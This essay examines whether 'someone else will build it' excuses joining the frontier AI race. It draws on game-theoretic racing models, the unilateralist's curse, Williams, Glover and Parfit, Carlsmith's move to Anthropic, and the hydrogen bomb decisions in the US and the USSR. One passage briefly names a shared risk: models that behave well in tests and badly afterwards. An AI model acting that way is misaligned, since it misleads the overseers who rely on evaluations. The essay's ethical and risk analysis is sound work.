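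In Gan's model, labs choose how much of their computing power to put into making models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the main version, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. A fifth lab adds nothing because every lab is already going as fast as it can. The figures illustrate how racing can raise the risk, and Gan does not offer them as estimates. They rest on a pessimistic scenario with a 75 percent risk and on an assumption about how hard labs race. Even so, a racing effect a tenth as large as the third lab's, or 2.2 points, would offset nearly all of the 2.5 points in the first example.

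The result for the fifth lab suggests that latecomers can defend joining on the grounds that the race was already at full speed, but their leaving could still make a difference. When one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, the other two slow down part of the way, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This is only 27 percent of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. A company already in the race should therefore estimate what would happen if it slowed down or left now, which may differ a good deal from what would have happened if it had never joined.

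Economists disagree about whether fear of catastrophe would restrain rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it would not, because a catastrophe hurts every player equally and so its harm cancels out when each compares waiting with deploying. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different result for two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. In its model, danger arises when the leading firm's capabilities exceed a safety threshold that rises steadily. If the danger is low, the firms only race. At intermediate levels they may either race or hold back, and at high levels racing is no longer stable, because a firm that pauses protects its own future profits. Restraint depends on whether a firm can make itself safer by waiting, which it can't do if a rival will cause the same disaster anyway.

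The models also give conflicting results on secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know one another's skill take more risks than teams that know nothing. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. Their model seems closer to the situation of companies that watch one another for years.

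None of this gives a real developer a usable value for *x*, and even its rough size is unknown. A sensible developer would work out the break-even point and then ask what evidence there is that the racing effect falls below it. If the break-even point is half a percentage point, the developer should admit that they cannot know whether the racing effect is smaller.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every group makes an honest estimate, the group that acts may be the one that made the biggest mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several groups that all want what is best for everyone, any of which can take a step that affects everyone. If the step is harmful, one group that overestimates its value is enough to cause the harm. Suppose ten groups judge independently and each has a 10 percent chance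 of wrongly going ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent. The same calculation applies to a pause that needs everyone's agreement, since one group can break it.

One remedy is for a group to imagine, before acting, that it is the most optimistic of all those who could act, and to ask what it would believe then. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a group acting alone should go ahead if its estimate of the benefit is above zero. With four groups, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation of its likely error above zero. Another remedy is to hold, or imagine, a majority vote among those able to act. But Bostrom and colleagues note that such a vote may be skewed, because it leaves out people who judged the project too dangerous and so never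 became able to carry it out. A vote among frontier AI developers would leave out such people.

The calculation assumes that the step is equally good or bad whoever takes it. A careful developer would reply that its own entry is beneficial and a careless company's is not. That is a fair reply, but each group can also be wrong about being the careful one. If ten groups each have an independent 10 percent chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one enters because of it is again 65 percent. The figure would be lower if the groups tended to make the same mistakes, and only 10 percent if they always erred together. But if they always erred together, the fact that other thoughtful people reached the same conclusion would be no evidence that it was right.

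*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support a norm of conformity, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents and mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures. A stronger reply for catastrophic technologies is that nobody would survive an extinction to record it.

### Risks that share a cause

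Developers use similar methods, so they could all fail because of the same flaw. Suppose 20 of the rivals' 25 percentage points of risk come from an unsolved problem, such as models that behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and the other 5 come from carelessness. A careful developer that uses the same methods can remove only those 5 points, so its *s* cannot be lower than 0.20 and the break-even point cannot be higher than 0.0125. A developer that estimates its *s* at 0.15 is claiming progress on the shared problem and should be able to point to it.

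Correlation can also reduce the risk a newcomer adds. In the break-even model, the first developer to succeed determines the outcome. Suppose instead that each powerful system could cause a catastrophe by itself, that the rivals' systems together carry a 25 percent risk and that the newcomer's carries 15 percent. If the two risks are independent, entry raises the total to about 36 percent. If the newcomer's system would fail only in cases where a rival's would fail too, the total stays at 25 percent. In either case, a safer system lowers the total only if it protects people from the dangerous ones, as Pachocki hopes OpenAI's will, or makes them safer.

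### One employee's estimate

A person deciding whether to take a job can use the same reasoning on a smaller scale, but must also ask who, if anyone, would fill the post instead. Let *f* be the chance that the company would hire somebody else if she declined. The expected effect of her joining on the risk is (1 − *f*) times the difference in risk between her holding the post and the post staying empty, plus *f* times the difference in risk between her holding it and her replacement holding it.

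A safety researcher might lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 in a million compared with leaving the post empty, while her likely replacement would lower it by 8. If *f*, the chance that someone else would fill the post, is 0.9, her joining lowers the risk by (0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × 2), or 2.8 in a million. If she finds by the same method that a job elsewhere would lower it by 4, taking this one instead leaves the risk 1.2 in a million higher. The same calculation applies to harm. With the same *f*, a capabilities researcher whose work adds 10 in a million, and whose replacement would do identical work, adds only 1 by joining. Whether this excuses the capabilities researcher is a separate question. Both researchers should also consider what the people they displace will do instead, since those people may go to a rival.

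Few applicants will know *f*, but they can ask how long the post has been open and how many people reached the final round. When specialists are scarce, a company that fills one post may leave another empty, so a quick replacement doesn't prove that *f* is close to 1.

The employer's own effect on the risk matters too. Carlsmith writes that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so working for a harmful one does harm. He thinks the good done by particular work can outweigh that harm. *Ten people on the inside* imagines a rushed, careless AI company with ten employees who worry about catastrophe. They have little influence, so they can introduce only safety measures that are cheap and make nobody else's job harder. The essay argues that they could still reduce the company's risk substantially. If so, a safety researcher might do more good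 at a careless company than at a careful one that already has many people like her.

Some of the essay's readers doubted it. One objected that almost every useful safety measure disrupts someone else's work, and that ten safety researchers picked at random would probably not achieve much. Before accepting a job, an applicant can test this by asking the safety team for an example of a measure that the company kept even though it slowed down a product team.

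## Whether "someone else will build it" excuses the builder

A builder who works through the break-even model may find that the risk of catastrophe would be much the same without them. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he had not. Hans Bethe had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb.

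People use "someone else will build it" to make two different claims. One is that the outcome would be the same if the builder abstained, which would at most remove an objection to building. The other is that the outcome would be worse, which would give the builder a reason to build. People easily confuse the two because both start from the same true statement that rivals will build the technology.

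### George and the keener chemist

In *Against Utilitarianism*, Bernard Williams imagines George, a new chemistry PhD who can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which strains the family and harms their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the job will then go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously.

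A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total well-being they produce, will tell George to accept, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams doubts that this can be the right answer, because he thinks the calculation leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He connects this idea with integrity, the unity between a person's actions and the commitments around which they have built their life. To follow the calculation, George would have to set aside his opposition to these weapons because another man doesn't share it.

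Williams did not think that people should always refuse the lesser evil. In his companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, whom soldiers will otherwise kill along with the rest. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. Integrity gives George a reason to refuse, but it does not show that everyone in his position must refuse. It can even be a reason to join, since a researcher who has spent ten years trying to make AI safe might join a frontier AI developer out of that commitment. So the argument answers the charge that people who refuse were obliged to build, but it is a much weaker objection to people who build.

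### Checking whether it really makes no difference

In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish edition of his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Jonathan Glover (2003) considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else would do it if he didn't. Glover points out that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, since somebody will always take those jobs too. Yet he thinks the argument is very hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their consequences.

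Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not refute this excuse. The philosopher David Lyons argued that "that" must include every feature of the act that affects its results. So if every qualified scientist accepted such a job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise take it, nothing would change. Leaving out what other people will do can be disastrous. A country in a nuclear stand-off might conclude that it should disarm, and be destroyed because it was the only one that did.

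Glover thinks it more promising to check whether the claim that refusing makes no difference still holds once side effects are counted. A scientist who declines the job can look for more useful research, while the person who takes it instead probably doesn't choose work by its usefulness. If he accepts, he makes the work more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly improve the moral climate of science, and he can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job and working as slowly as he dares could also harm him, because someone who constantly deceives in one part of life may find it hard to keep deceit out of the rest. Glover also describes spirals, in which each person who acts in a certain way makes others more likely to do the same.

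Williams doubted that effects like these could change the answer for George, who was not a public figure and whose rivals had probably made up their minds. AI researchers are more visible. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted the public warnings from Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, so his leaving made a difference even if Anthropic replaced him within a week.

Side effects won't always favour refusal. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family to support and almost no chance of other work, and accepts that taking the job may then be better on balance. If the scientist refuses anyway, he avoids taking part himself, but other people will probably be worse off. Glover suspects that we approve of such refusals because we admire the people who make them, and confuse judging a person with judging an act.

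Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) sets out an awkward consequence of his position. If people generally believed that they may do bad things whenever it makes no difference, they would use specious versions of the argument to rationalise terrible behaviour. Glover answers that a morality can consistently require people to keep parts of it secret. That might work for one chemist with a private reason, but it doesn't help AI companies, whose leaders have made the argument in public, where every rival can use it.

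### Five builders who are all excused

Suppose five companies are racing to build a certain kind of AI. If four or more race, the competition will make them all skip the safety tests, and a catastrophe will follow. If three or fewer race, they will have time to test and nothing will go wrong. Each company says, correctly, that if it dropped out, the other four would still cause the catastrophe. If this excuses one of them, it excuses them all, and nobody has done anything wrong when the catastrophe happens, even though any two of them could have prevented it by leaving.

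In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that this reasoning fails because it considers only the effects of single acts. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. An act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He thinks any plausible moral theory has to accept this, including theories that do not judge acts only by their consequences.

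Parfit defines the relevant group as the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted otherwise. This includes both shooters and excludes bystanders. It doesn't pick out a single group among the five companies, because any two of them would have prevented the harm by acting otherwise, and there are ten possible pairs. Parfit meets the same problem in a case where five people stand on a platform to rescue trapped miners, though the weight of four would be enough. He says that the five together save the miners, even though each was unnecessary, and concedes that his definition needs an addition. If all five rescuers deserve credit, it would be odd to blame none of the five companies.

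He adds that a rescuer who believes the group is already large enough has no moral reason to join it. A company might argue similarly that, with four rivals already racing, it has no moral reason to stay out. But while there were only four, any one of them could have prevented the catastrophe by leaving. Once the fifth joined, none of the five could prevent it alone, and each could truthfully say that the others would be enough to cause it. If the fifth leaves, the other four lose that excuse.

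Parfit also describes a case in which a similar defense succeeds. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save another person's life, but only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man at once, without pain. Parfit holds that Y should do it and that only X has wronged the man. The man was about to die anyway, Y's act does great good, and Y would not have killed him if X had not poisoned him first.

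Careful developers see themselves as Y. A developer is in Y's position only if its participation does real good and it builds only because others have already made the danger unavoidable. A company that would build the same systems for profit if it had no rivals is not in that position, even if everything it says about its rivals is true.

### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

In November 2025, Carlsmith published his essay about leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He gives a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's entire future. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing, or playing an important role in, human extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone who works there should face this. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such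 a risk on every living person.

He also does not think anyone has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, which relied on luck or on AIs solving the problem for us. He argues that the medical and economic benefits do not justify the risk, and probably would not even for an entirely selfish person, who would do better to wait at least a few years while safety improved. He concludes that "the only viable justifications" for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway, but he considers some justifications of this form bad, such as "I want to be part of the action".

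Carlsmith supports what he calls capability restraint, which means using coordination and enforcement to ensure that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company, including Anthropic, try now. But he denies that Anthropic should therefore shut down on its own in the actual world, or that nobody worried about safety should work there. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race to build superintelligence and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

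He believes Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. His case for taking the job does not depend entirely on this, since he thinks safety work can be right even inside a harmful company. He admits that his move further concentrates safety researchers in one company, and that people may read it as an endorsement, which is partly why he published his reasons. If he comes to think the move was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave.

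One reader said that Carlsmith's essay fully justified not working at Anthropic, but that he had drawn the opposite conclusion. The reader accused him of contorting his reasoning to defend a choice he knew was wrong, and of ignoring the option of working against the company, for example by lobbying for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the same considerations differently. Readers can't determine his motives from the essay. The objection about alternatives is stronger, because the fact that rivals would build superintelligence anyway doesn't show that joining one of them is the best use of his time. Carlsmith does argue that people inside companies can also promote restraint, by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But he says that much of his uncertainty is about what else he might do, and he chooses not to explain his thinking about it.

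A third reader asked what conditions should make Anthropic drop out. The essay does not name any, so an outsider cannot tell whether they have been met.

### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

The race resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing whatever the others do, but if they all race, they all end up worse off than if none had. Some philosophers think that someone in this position should not treat the others' choices as fixed. If the companies reason in much the same way, they will probably reach the same decision, so each should choose as if it were choosing for all of them. A related idea is that each should follow the policy it would have picked for all of them before knowing which company it was. Either idea might imply that Anthropic should stop.

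Carlsmith takes this reasoning seriously, but replies that some current and potential competitors profess beliefs and intentions suggesting they would race even if everyone else agreed to stop. Their decisions do not follow his, so he can't choose for them. He mentions that some theories might tell him to follow the policy those rivals would adopt if they were wiser, but he finds this less natural.

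Whether the reply succeeds depends on how many such rivals there are and what they could do alone. Suppose that one of the five companies in the example would race regardless and the other four reason alike. If those four stop, only one is left and there is no catastrophe. The reply works in this example only if four companies would race regardless. Superintelligence may be different, since a single determined developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe. But that developer would probably take longer if the others had stopped, because it would have fewer discoveries to copy, and the delay could allow time for safety research or for agreeing on enforcement. Carlsmith's reply therefore needs a claim about how soon the determined rivals would succeed alone, and he does not make one.

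### An excuse that makes itself true

The prediction that "someone else will build it" can be self-fulfilling, true only because developers believe it. Suppose five companies are building a technology, and each would gladly stop if it expected the others to stop. Each hears the others call the technology inevitable, concludes that they will continue, and continues too. Their predictions come true, although none of them wanted to race. A developer that says its rivals will never stop therefore also gives them a reason to expect it to continue.

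The same thing can happen in small steps. If ten developers each add one percentage point of risk a month, and each calls its own contribution small compared with the risk the others are creating, the total rises by ten points a month.

This objection fails if a company's rivals really would continue whatever anyone else did, and the company can't always tell whether they would. But it can learn something by offering what Parfit describes as a conditional agreement, in which each party promises to hold back provided that all the others promise the same. If the parties keep their word, each has a reason to join, because the agreement takes effect only if everyone does. Parfit notes that large groups will rarely reach unanimity, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. The harder problem is checking that everyone complies. A builder who sincerely regrets the race loses little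 by making the offer, since it binds nobody until the others accept. Refusing to make it gives us a reason to doubt that the builder is building because of its rivals.

### When the argument works

The excuse works best for someone who can name the rivals, show that they would create the same danger about as soon, and give evidence that they would do so whatever anyone else did. That person must also do some good that a replacement would not, and be willing to stop if the rivals would too. A safety researcher who joins one of several determined developers might meet all these conditions. She could then use the argument to answer the objection that she is making things worse, but not the objection that the work is wrong in itself.

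A capabilities researcher whose replacement would do identical work has a weaker case. His leaving might change nothing, but the same is true of many of his colleagues, and together they are building the thing he fears. If his best reason for staying is that someone else would take his place, he is in the same position as each of the two shooters.

Chief executives have the weakest claim to this excuse and can rarely use it truthfully, because their own decisions help determine whether someone else builds the technology. Their rivals watch what they do, their companies would be hard to replace quickly, and they are among the few people who could propose a joint halt and be taken seriously.

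## Refusing or joining the hydrogen bomb in the United States and the Soviet Union

Manhattan Project scientists debated the hydrogen bomb before anyone knew how to build one, whereas most of them had begun to debate the atomic bomb only when it was nearly finished. Those who feared the hydrogen bomb could therefore still decline to invent it. They also had to decide how much weight to give the claim that the Soviet Union would build it anyway.

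A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion in heavy forms of hydrogen. Physicists had discussed the idea, which they called the Super, since 1942. It became urgent in September 1949, when an American plane picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test. Lewis Strauss sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, and he proposed an effort as large as the one that had produced the atomic bomb. The commission sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, a panel of nine scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer.

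### The report of 30 October 1949

Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met in Washington for a weekend, and none of them would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although they gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They supported other work on nuclear weapons. They recommended making atomic bombs suitable for battlefield use, and they strongly favoured the "booster", an atomic bomb with a little fusion fuel in it.

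The members of the General Advisory Committee objected to the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, because its power had no inherent limit. Once designers could ignite it, they could make the explosion as large as they wanted by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. A bomb that an aircraft could carry might devastate hundreds of square miles, and one delivered by ship could be larger still. The members wrote that using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. All eight hoped that nobody would develop it, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise.

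Six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". They thought that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They accepted that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, but argued that American work on the bomb would not deter it from doing so. If the Soviets ever used the bomb, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

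Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote separately and in stronger terms. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the President to tell the world that starting to develop it was wrong on fundamental ethical principles. They added that he could invite other nations to join a pledge not to build one. They thought such a pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country would have to test its bomb and others would very probably detect the preparations or the test.

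Fermi and Rabi condemned the Super in stronger moral language than the majority did, but their commitment against building it was weaker. The majority wanted an unconditional renunciation, while Fermi and Rabi wanted one that depended on the Soviet reply. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) points out that a conditional renunciation implies that the United States would need the Super if the Soviets built it, and that Fermi and Rabi did not explain why. Yet they had written that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. Their position makes most sense if they wanted a world in which nobody had the Super, since a joint pledge might achieve that when a one-sided promise might not. But anyone who calls a weapon evil in any light still has to explain why it could be right to build it if a rival has it.

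### Technical, strategic and moral grounds

Opponents of the hydrogen bomb gave several kinds of reasons, which different events could undermine. Technical doubts would disappear if somebody found a workable design. In 1949 the only way to learn whether a design worked was to build and detonate it, and Oppenheimer wondered whether the bomb would be so cumbersome that only an ox cart could deliver it.

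The strategic objection was that the Super would add little to what the United States already had. Lee DuBridge, a committee member and the president of Caltech, worked through the figures in December. The area that a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area. He thought thirty atomic bombs would probably do as well against any realistic target. Each Super would use material and reactor time that could produce about eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he reckoned that the Super was only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed. A bomb delivered by ship would also favour the Soviet Union, which had far fewer important port cities to lose.

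The moral objection was that the Super could only be used to annihilate whole cities. Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, thought this objection was confused. He asked Truman what ethical difference there could be between one Super that scorched 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that destroyed the same area. The question was hard for scientists who had just recommended more atomic bombs. DuBridge answered that nobody needed to show that the atomic bomb was moral and the Super immoral. He argued that if the country's moral position was already bad, it should try to improve it rather than make it worse.

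Having done one terrible thing does not entitle anyone to do a worse one, but DuBridge's answer holds only if the Super was worse, which McMahon denied. The committee's better reply was that commanders could aim an atomic bomb at a military target, whereas a Super was too large for almost any target except a city.

### The case for building and Truman's decision

Edward Teller had pressed for the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, since the war. He wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that if it was possible, it was "out of our powers to prevent it", and scientists could only delay it by some years. In October 1949 he told colleagues at Los Alamos that the American situation would be hopeless if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first. After Truman's decision he called physicists back to the weapons laboratories. He wrote that their job was to find out how the laws of nature could serve human purposes,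 and that it was the job of the American people and their representatives to decide whether to build the bomb. Teller had not kept to this otherwise reasonable division of labour, because he had lobbied members of Congress to support the bomb.

Ernest Lawrence, the Nobel laureate who directed the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, lobbied too. He and his colleague Luis Alvarez told McMahon that for the first time they feared America might lose a war. They thought the Soviets might already be ahead, partly because the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa was one of the world's leading authorities on the light elements. But Kapitsa had left the Soviet bomb project almost four years earlier, and Stalin had since dismissed him from his own institute. Other Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb, however.

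The five atomic energy commissioners split, and in November their chairman, David Lilienthal (1949), sent Truman their views in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. Lilienthal and two others advised against building the bomb for the time being. One of them, the physicist Henry Smyth, argued that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the Super if that failed and the military agreed. Dean thought renouncing the Super publicly would hand the Soviets a potential monopoly and might shake the confidence of America's friends in Western Europe.

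Strauss also put his case to Smyth as a series of written questions. Smyth agreed that the Soviets could build a Super and that it was reasonable to assume they might try. When Strauss asked whether the United States could then afford not to have one, Smyth wrote "I don't know", and asked in return whether the country could afford the international situation it had helped to create. Strauss called this an oversimplification. But Smyth had noticed that Strauss treated Soviet behaviour as fixed, when it might depend partly on what the United States did.

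Truman relied heavily on his Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, who could not see how to persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting, Truman announced that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. He did not first offer Moscow the pledge Fermi and Rabi had suggested, or make the secret approach Gordon Dean and Strauss had wanted, so he lost the chance to learn how Stalin would have answered.

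### Changing sides

Galison and Bernstein show that most of the leading scientists changed sides on the hydrogen bomb, some several times, and that Teller was the most consistent. These changes complicate the common account of a contest between Teller's camp and Oppenheimer's.

| | During the war | Autumn 1945 | 1947 to mid-1949 | October 1949 to January 1950 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | For | Against | Reluctantly for | Against | Accepted it in 1951 |
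| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, if the Soviets agreed | Worked on it |
| Lawrence | For | Against | Little involved | For | For |
| Arthur Compton | For | Against | For | For | Asked for a halt to testing in 1954 |
| Teller | For | For | For | For | For |

These scientists changed their minds about the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, in response to events. Several turned against it after Hiroshima, and some turned back when talks on international control failed at the end of 1946. The Soviet atomic test then divided them. But some had taken positions that such events should not have changed. In September 1945 Compton reported that he, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the human disaster that the Super would cause. Someone who really holds that view should not drop it because the enemy has become more threatening, yet by 1947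 or 1948 Compton was urging Washington to get the Super first.

Scientists' views on the hydrogen bomb could change quickly. On 21 October 1949 Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, and nine days later he signed the statement that it should never be produced. He credited the change to Conant, who had told the committee that he opposed the weapon on moral grounds. On the Saturday of the meeting Fermi still thought that the country had to explore the bomb and build it, and could decide separately whether to use it, but by Sunday he was calling it evil. Conant may have made his colleagues think about a question they had been avoiding, or a tired committee may simply have followed him. Oppenheimer suggested in 1957 that going along had been a mistake.

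### Bethe refuses, then joins

Hans Bethe came close to joining the work on the hydrogen bomb in October 1949, when Teller visited him at Cornell. Bethe then talked at length with the physicists Victor Weisskopf and George Placzek. He and Weisskopf agreed that after a war with hydrogen bombs, even one that America won, the world would not be the one they wanted to preserve, and Bethe told Teller he would not join.

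In February 1950 Hans Bethe wrote to the director of Los Alamos that developing the weapon was morally wrong and unwise for national security, and that he would not take part even in discussions of it, though a war might change his mind. He argued publicly that America differed from the Soviet Union in the means it was willing to use, so Americans could not defend their values by obliterating every Russian city. The only reason he saw to develop the bomb was that the Soviets might get it first and force the United States to surrender. With eleven other physicists, he asked the country to pledge never to use the hydrogen bomb first.

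After war broke out in Korea in June 1950, Bethe reluctantly agreed to consult on the bomb, still hoping that it would prove impossible. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the fusion reaction in Teller's design would die out. Then, early in 1951, Ulam and Teller found a way to use radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel. Bethe now thought that the weapon could certainly be built and that the race to build it was real, and he joined the effort. He later gave as further reasons that somebody else would have done the work if he had not, and that he might still be a force for disarmament at Los Alamos. He also said that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

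Bethe was more consistent than that remark suggests. He had said beforehand what would change his mind, and both a war and a workable design followed. His position is also consistent if the bomb's only purpose was to stop the Soviets from using theirs, but he could not hold the government to that purpose. He had asked for a pledge not to use the bomb first, and he helped build it even though the government never gave one.

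The argument that somebody else would have done the work is weaker for good theorists, because they were scarce and a refusal could leave a gap. In March 1950 the director of Los Alamos complained that the lack of enthusiasm of men like Oppenheimer, Bethe and Weisskopf was discouraging others from coming. A year later the Princeton physicist John Wheeler, who had joined the project, called the shortage of people with ideas "terrifying" and begged Richard Feynman to help, but Feynman declined.

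Bethe and Teller disagreed about whether these gaps in staffing slowed the work. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the decisive idea had come through a series of accidents, that nearly every other scientist would have given up, and that more people would not have helped. Teller maintained that the idea followed naturally from earlier work and that a bigger effort would have produced it years sooner. Both men had reasons to favor their own accounts, since Bethe was defending Oppenheimer against the charge of delaying the bomb and Teller was justifying his complaints. If Bethe was right, nobody else would soon have done what Teller did. Bethe joined fully only once the idea existed, and others could have done his part more easily than Teller's.

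### "Technically sweet"

At his 1954 security clearance hearing, Oppenheimer testified that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said it had been like that with the atomic bomb.

People often quote Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark as a confession that curiosity overrides conscience. It may be one, but he was answering accusations that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb, so he had good reason to stress how readily he came to accept it. In 1952, after the design he called sweet had emerged, he served on a State Department panel that tried to prevent the first full test. The panel reasoned that nobody could develop the weapon without testing it, so a ban on tests would stop both countries. The proposal found no support in Washington.

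Whatever his motives were, the new design was a poor reason to abandon the position of 1949. The committee had expected the bomb to be feasible, and the majority had rejected it because it was too destructive. The invention made the bomb cheaper and more certain to work, which resolved the technical doubts and some of the strategic ones but made the moral objection more pressing. Scientists who intend to refuse on moral grounds should therefore state those grounds separately from any prediction that the technology will not work, because a later technical advance may otherwise seem to refute both.

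Most Americans who refused to work on the hydrogen bomb suffered little for it. Feynman and the others who stayed away kept their careers. Oppenheimer suffered heavily when the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his clearance in June 1954, but he had been the government's chief scientific adviser on the weapon and had enemies for other reasons. Conant lost an election for the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences, and one of Lawrence's allies told the FBI that he had helped defeat Conant.

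### Soviet scientists under Stalin

A Soviet physicist who refused could lose more than a security clearance. Kapitsa left the Soviet atomic project at the end of 1945, after writing to Stalin to complain about Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran it. He compared Beria to a conductor who could not read the score. He also thought Soviet scientists should look for a cheaper route to the bomb than copying the Americans. Stalin let him leave, but took away his institute in 1946. Kapitsa spent the following years doing experiments at his country house.

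In his letters to Stalin, Kapitsa objected to how Beria managed the project and not to the bomb itself. Some admirers have still credited him with a moral refusal, and Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the country, remembered him turning down military research on principle. Kapitsa may have kept a moral objection to himself, since telling Stalin that the bomb was wrong would have been far more dangerous than telling him that Beria was incompetent, but the evidence that he had one is weak.

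Lev Landau, the leading Soviet theorist, had spent a year in prison in 1938 and 1939, and Kapitsa had secured his release. He did important calculations for the Soviet bombs, but by most accounts he did so unwillingly and to protect himself. When Stalin died in March 1953, Landau told a colleague that he was no longer afraid and would not do this work any more, and he handed it over. The timing is good evidence that fear had kept him at it. Landau helped to build the weapon, but he deserves much less blame than someone who did the same work freely.

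Andrei Sakharov's case is different because he believed in the work. By his own account, he had turned down two earlier offers to join the weapons programme, and the third time, in 1948, nobody asked for his consent. But he also wrote that he chose to put his energy into the work. He thought a Soviet hydrogen bomb was vital to the balance of power and therefore to peace. Strauss made nearly the same argument for an American bomb, though the Soviet Union was the side that was behind.

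Parity gave him a reason to match the American bomb, but not to go on testing ever larger ones in the atmosphere. In June 1958 Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, estimated what the tests would do to people. Neutrons from any nuclear explosion turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which enters human tissue and remains radioactive for thousands of years. He assumed that:

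- each megaton would eventually give every person a dose of 0.00075 roentgens, the unit of radiation then in use;
- each roentgen would cause three cases of serious harm for every 10,000 people;
- the world's population over those millennia would average 30 billion.

Multiplying these gives about 6,600 victims per megaton, counting illness as well as death. Including shorter-lived fallout raised the figure to about 10,000. He believed countries had already tested roughly 50 megatons, which at that rate meant 500,000 victims.

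Sakharov's estimate is consistent with modern ones. Von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, scales his carbon-14 figure up to all 440 megatons exploded in the atmosphere, which gives 3 million victims. Modern estimates of dose and cancer risk give 1.3 to 5.2 million. Sakharov assumed too large a population and too low a cancer risk, and these errors roughly cancel. Both calculations assume that risk is proportional to dose even at the smallest doses, so a tiny risk to billions of people adds up to many victims.

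Sakharov also objected to testing on moral grounds. When its defenders compared its victims with those of cars, he replied that cars improve people's lives and kill only in accidents, usually caused by carelessness, whereas every test was certain to do harm. He also argued that nobody could trace a death to a particular test, so the crime could not be punished, and that the future generations who would suffer most could not defend themselves.

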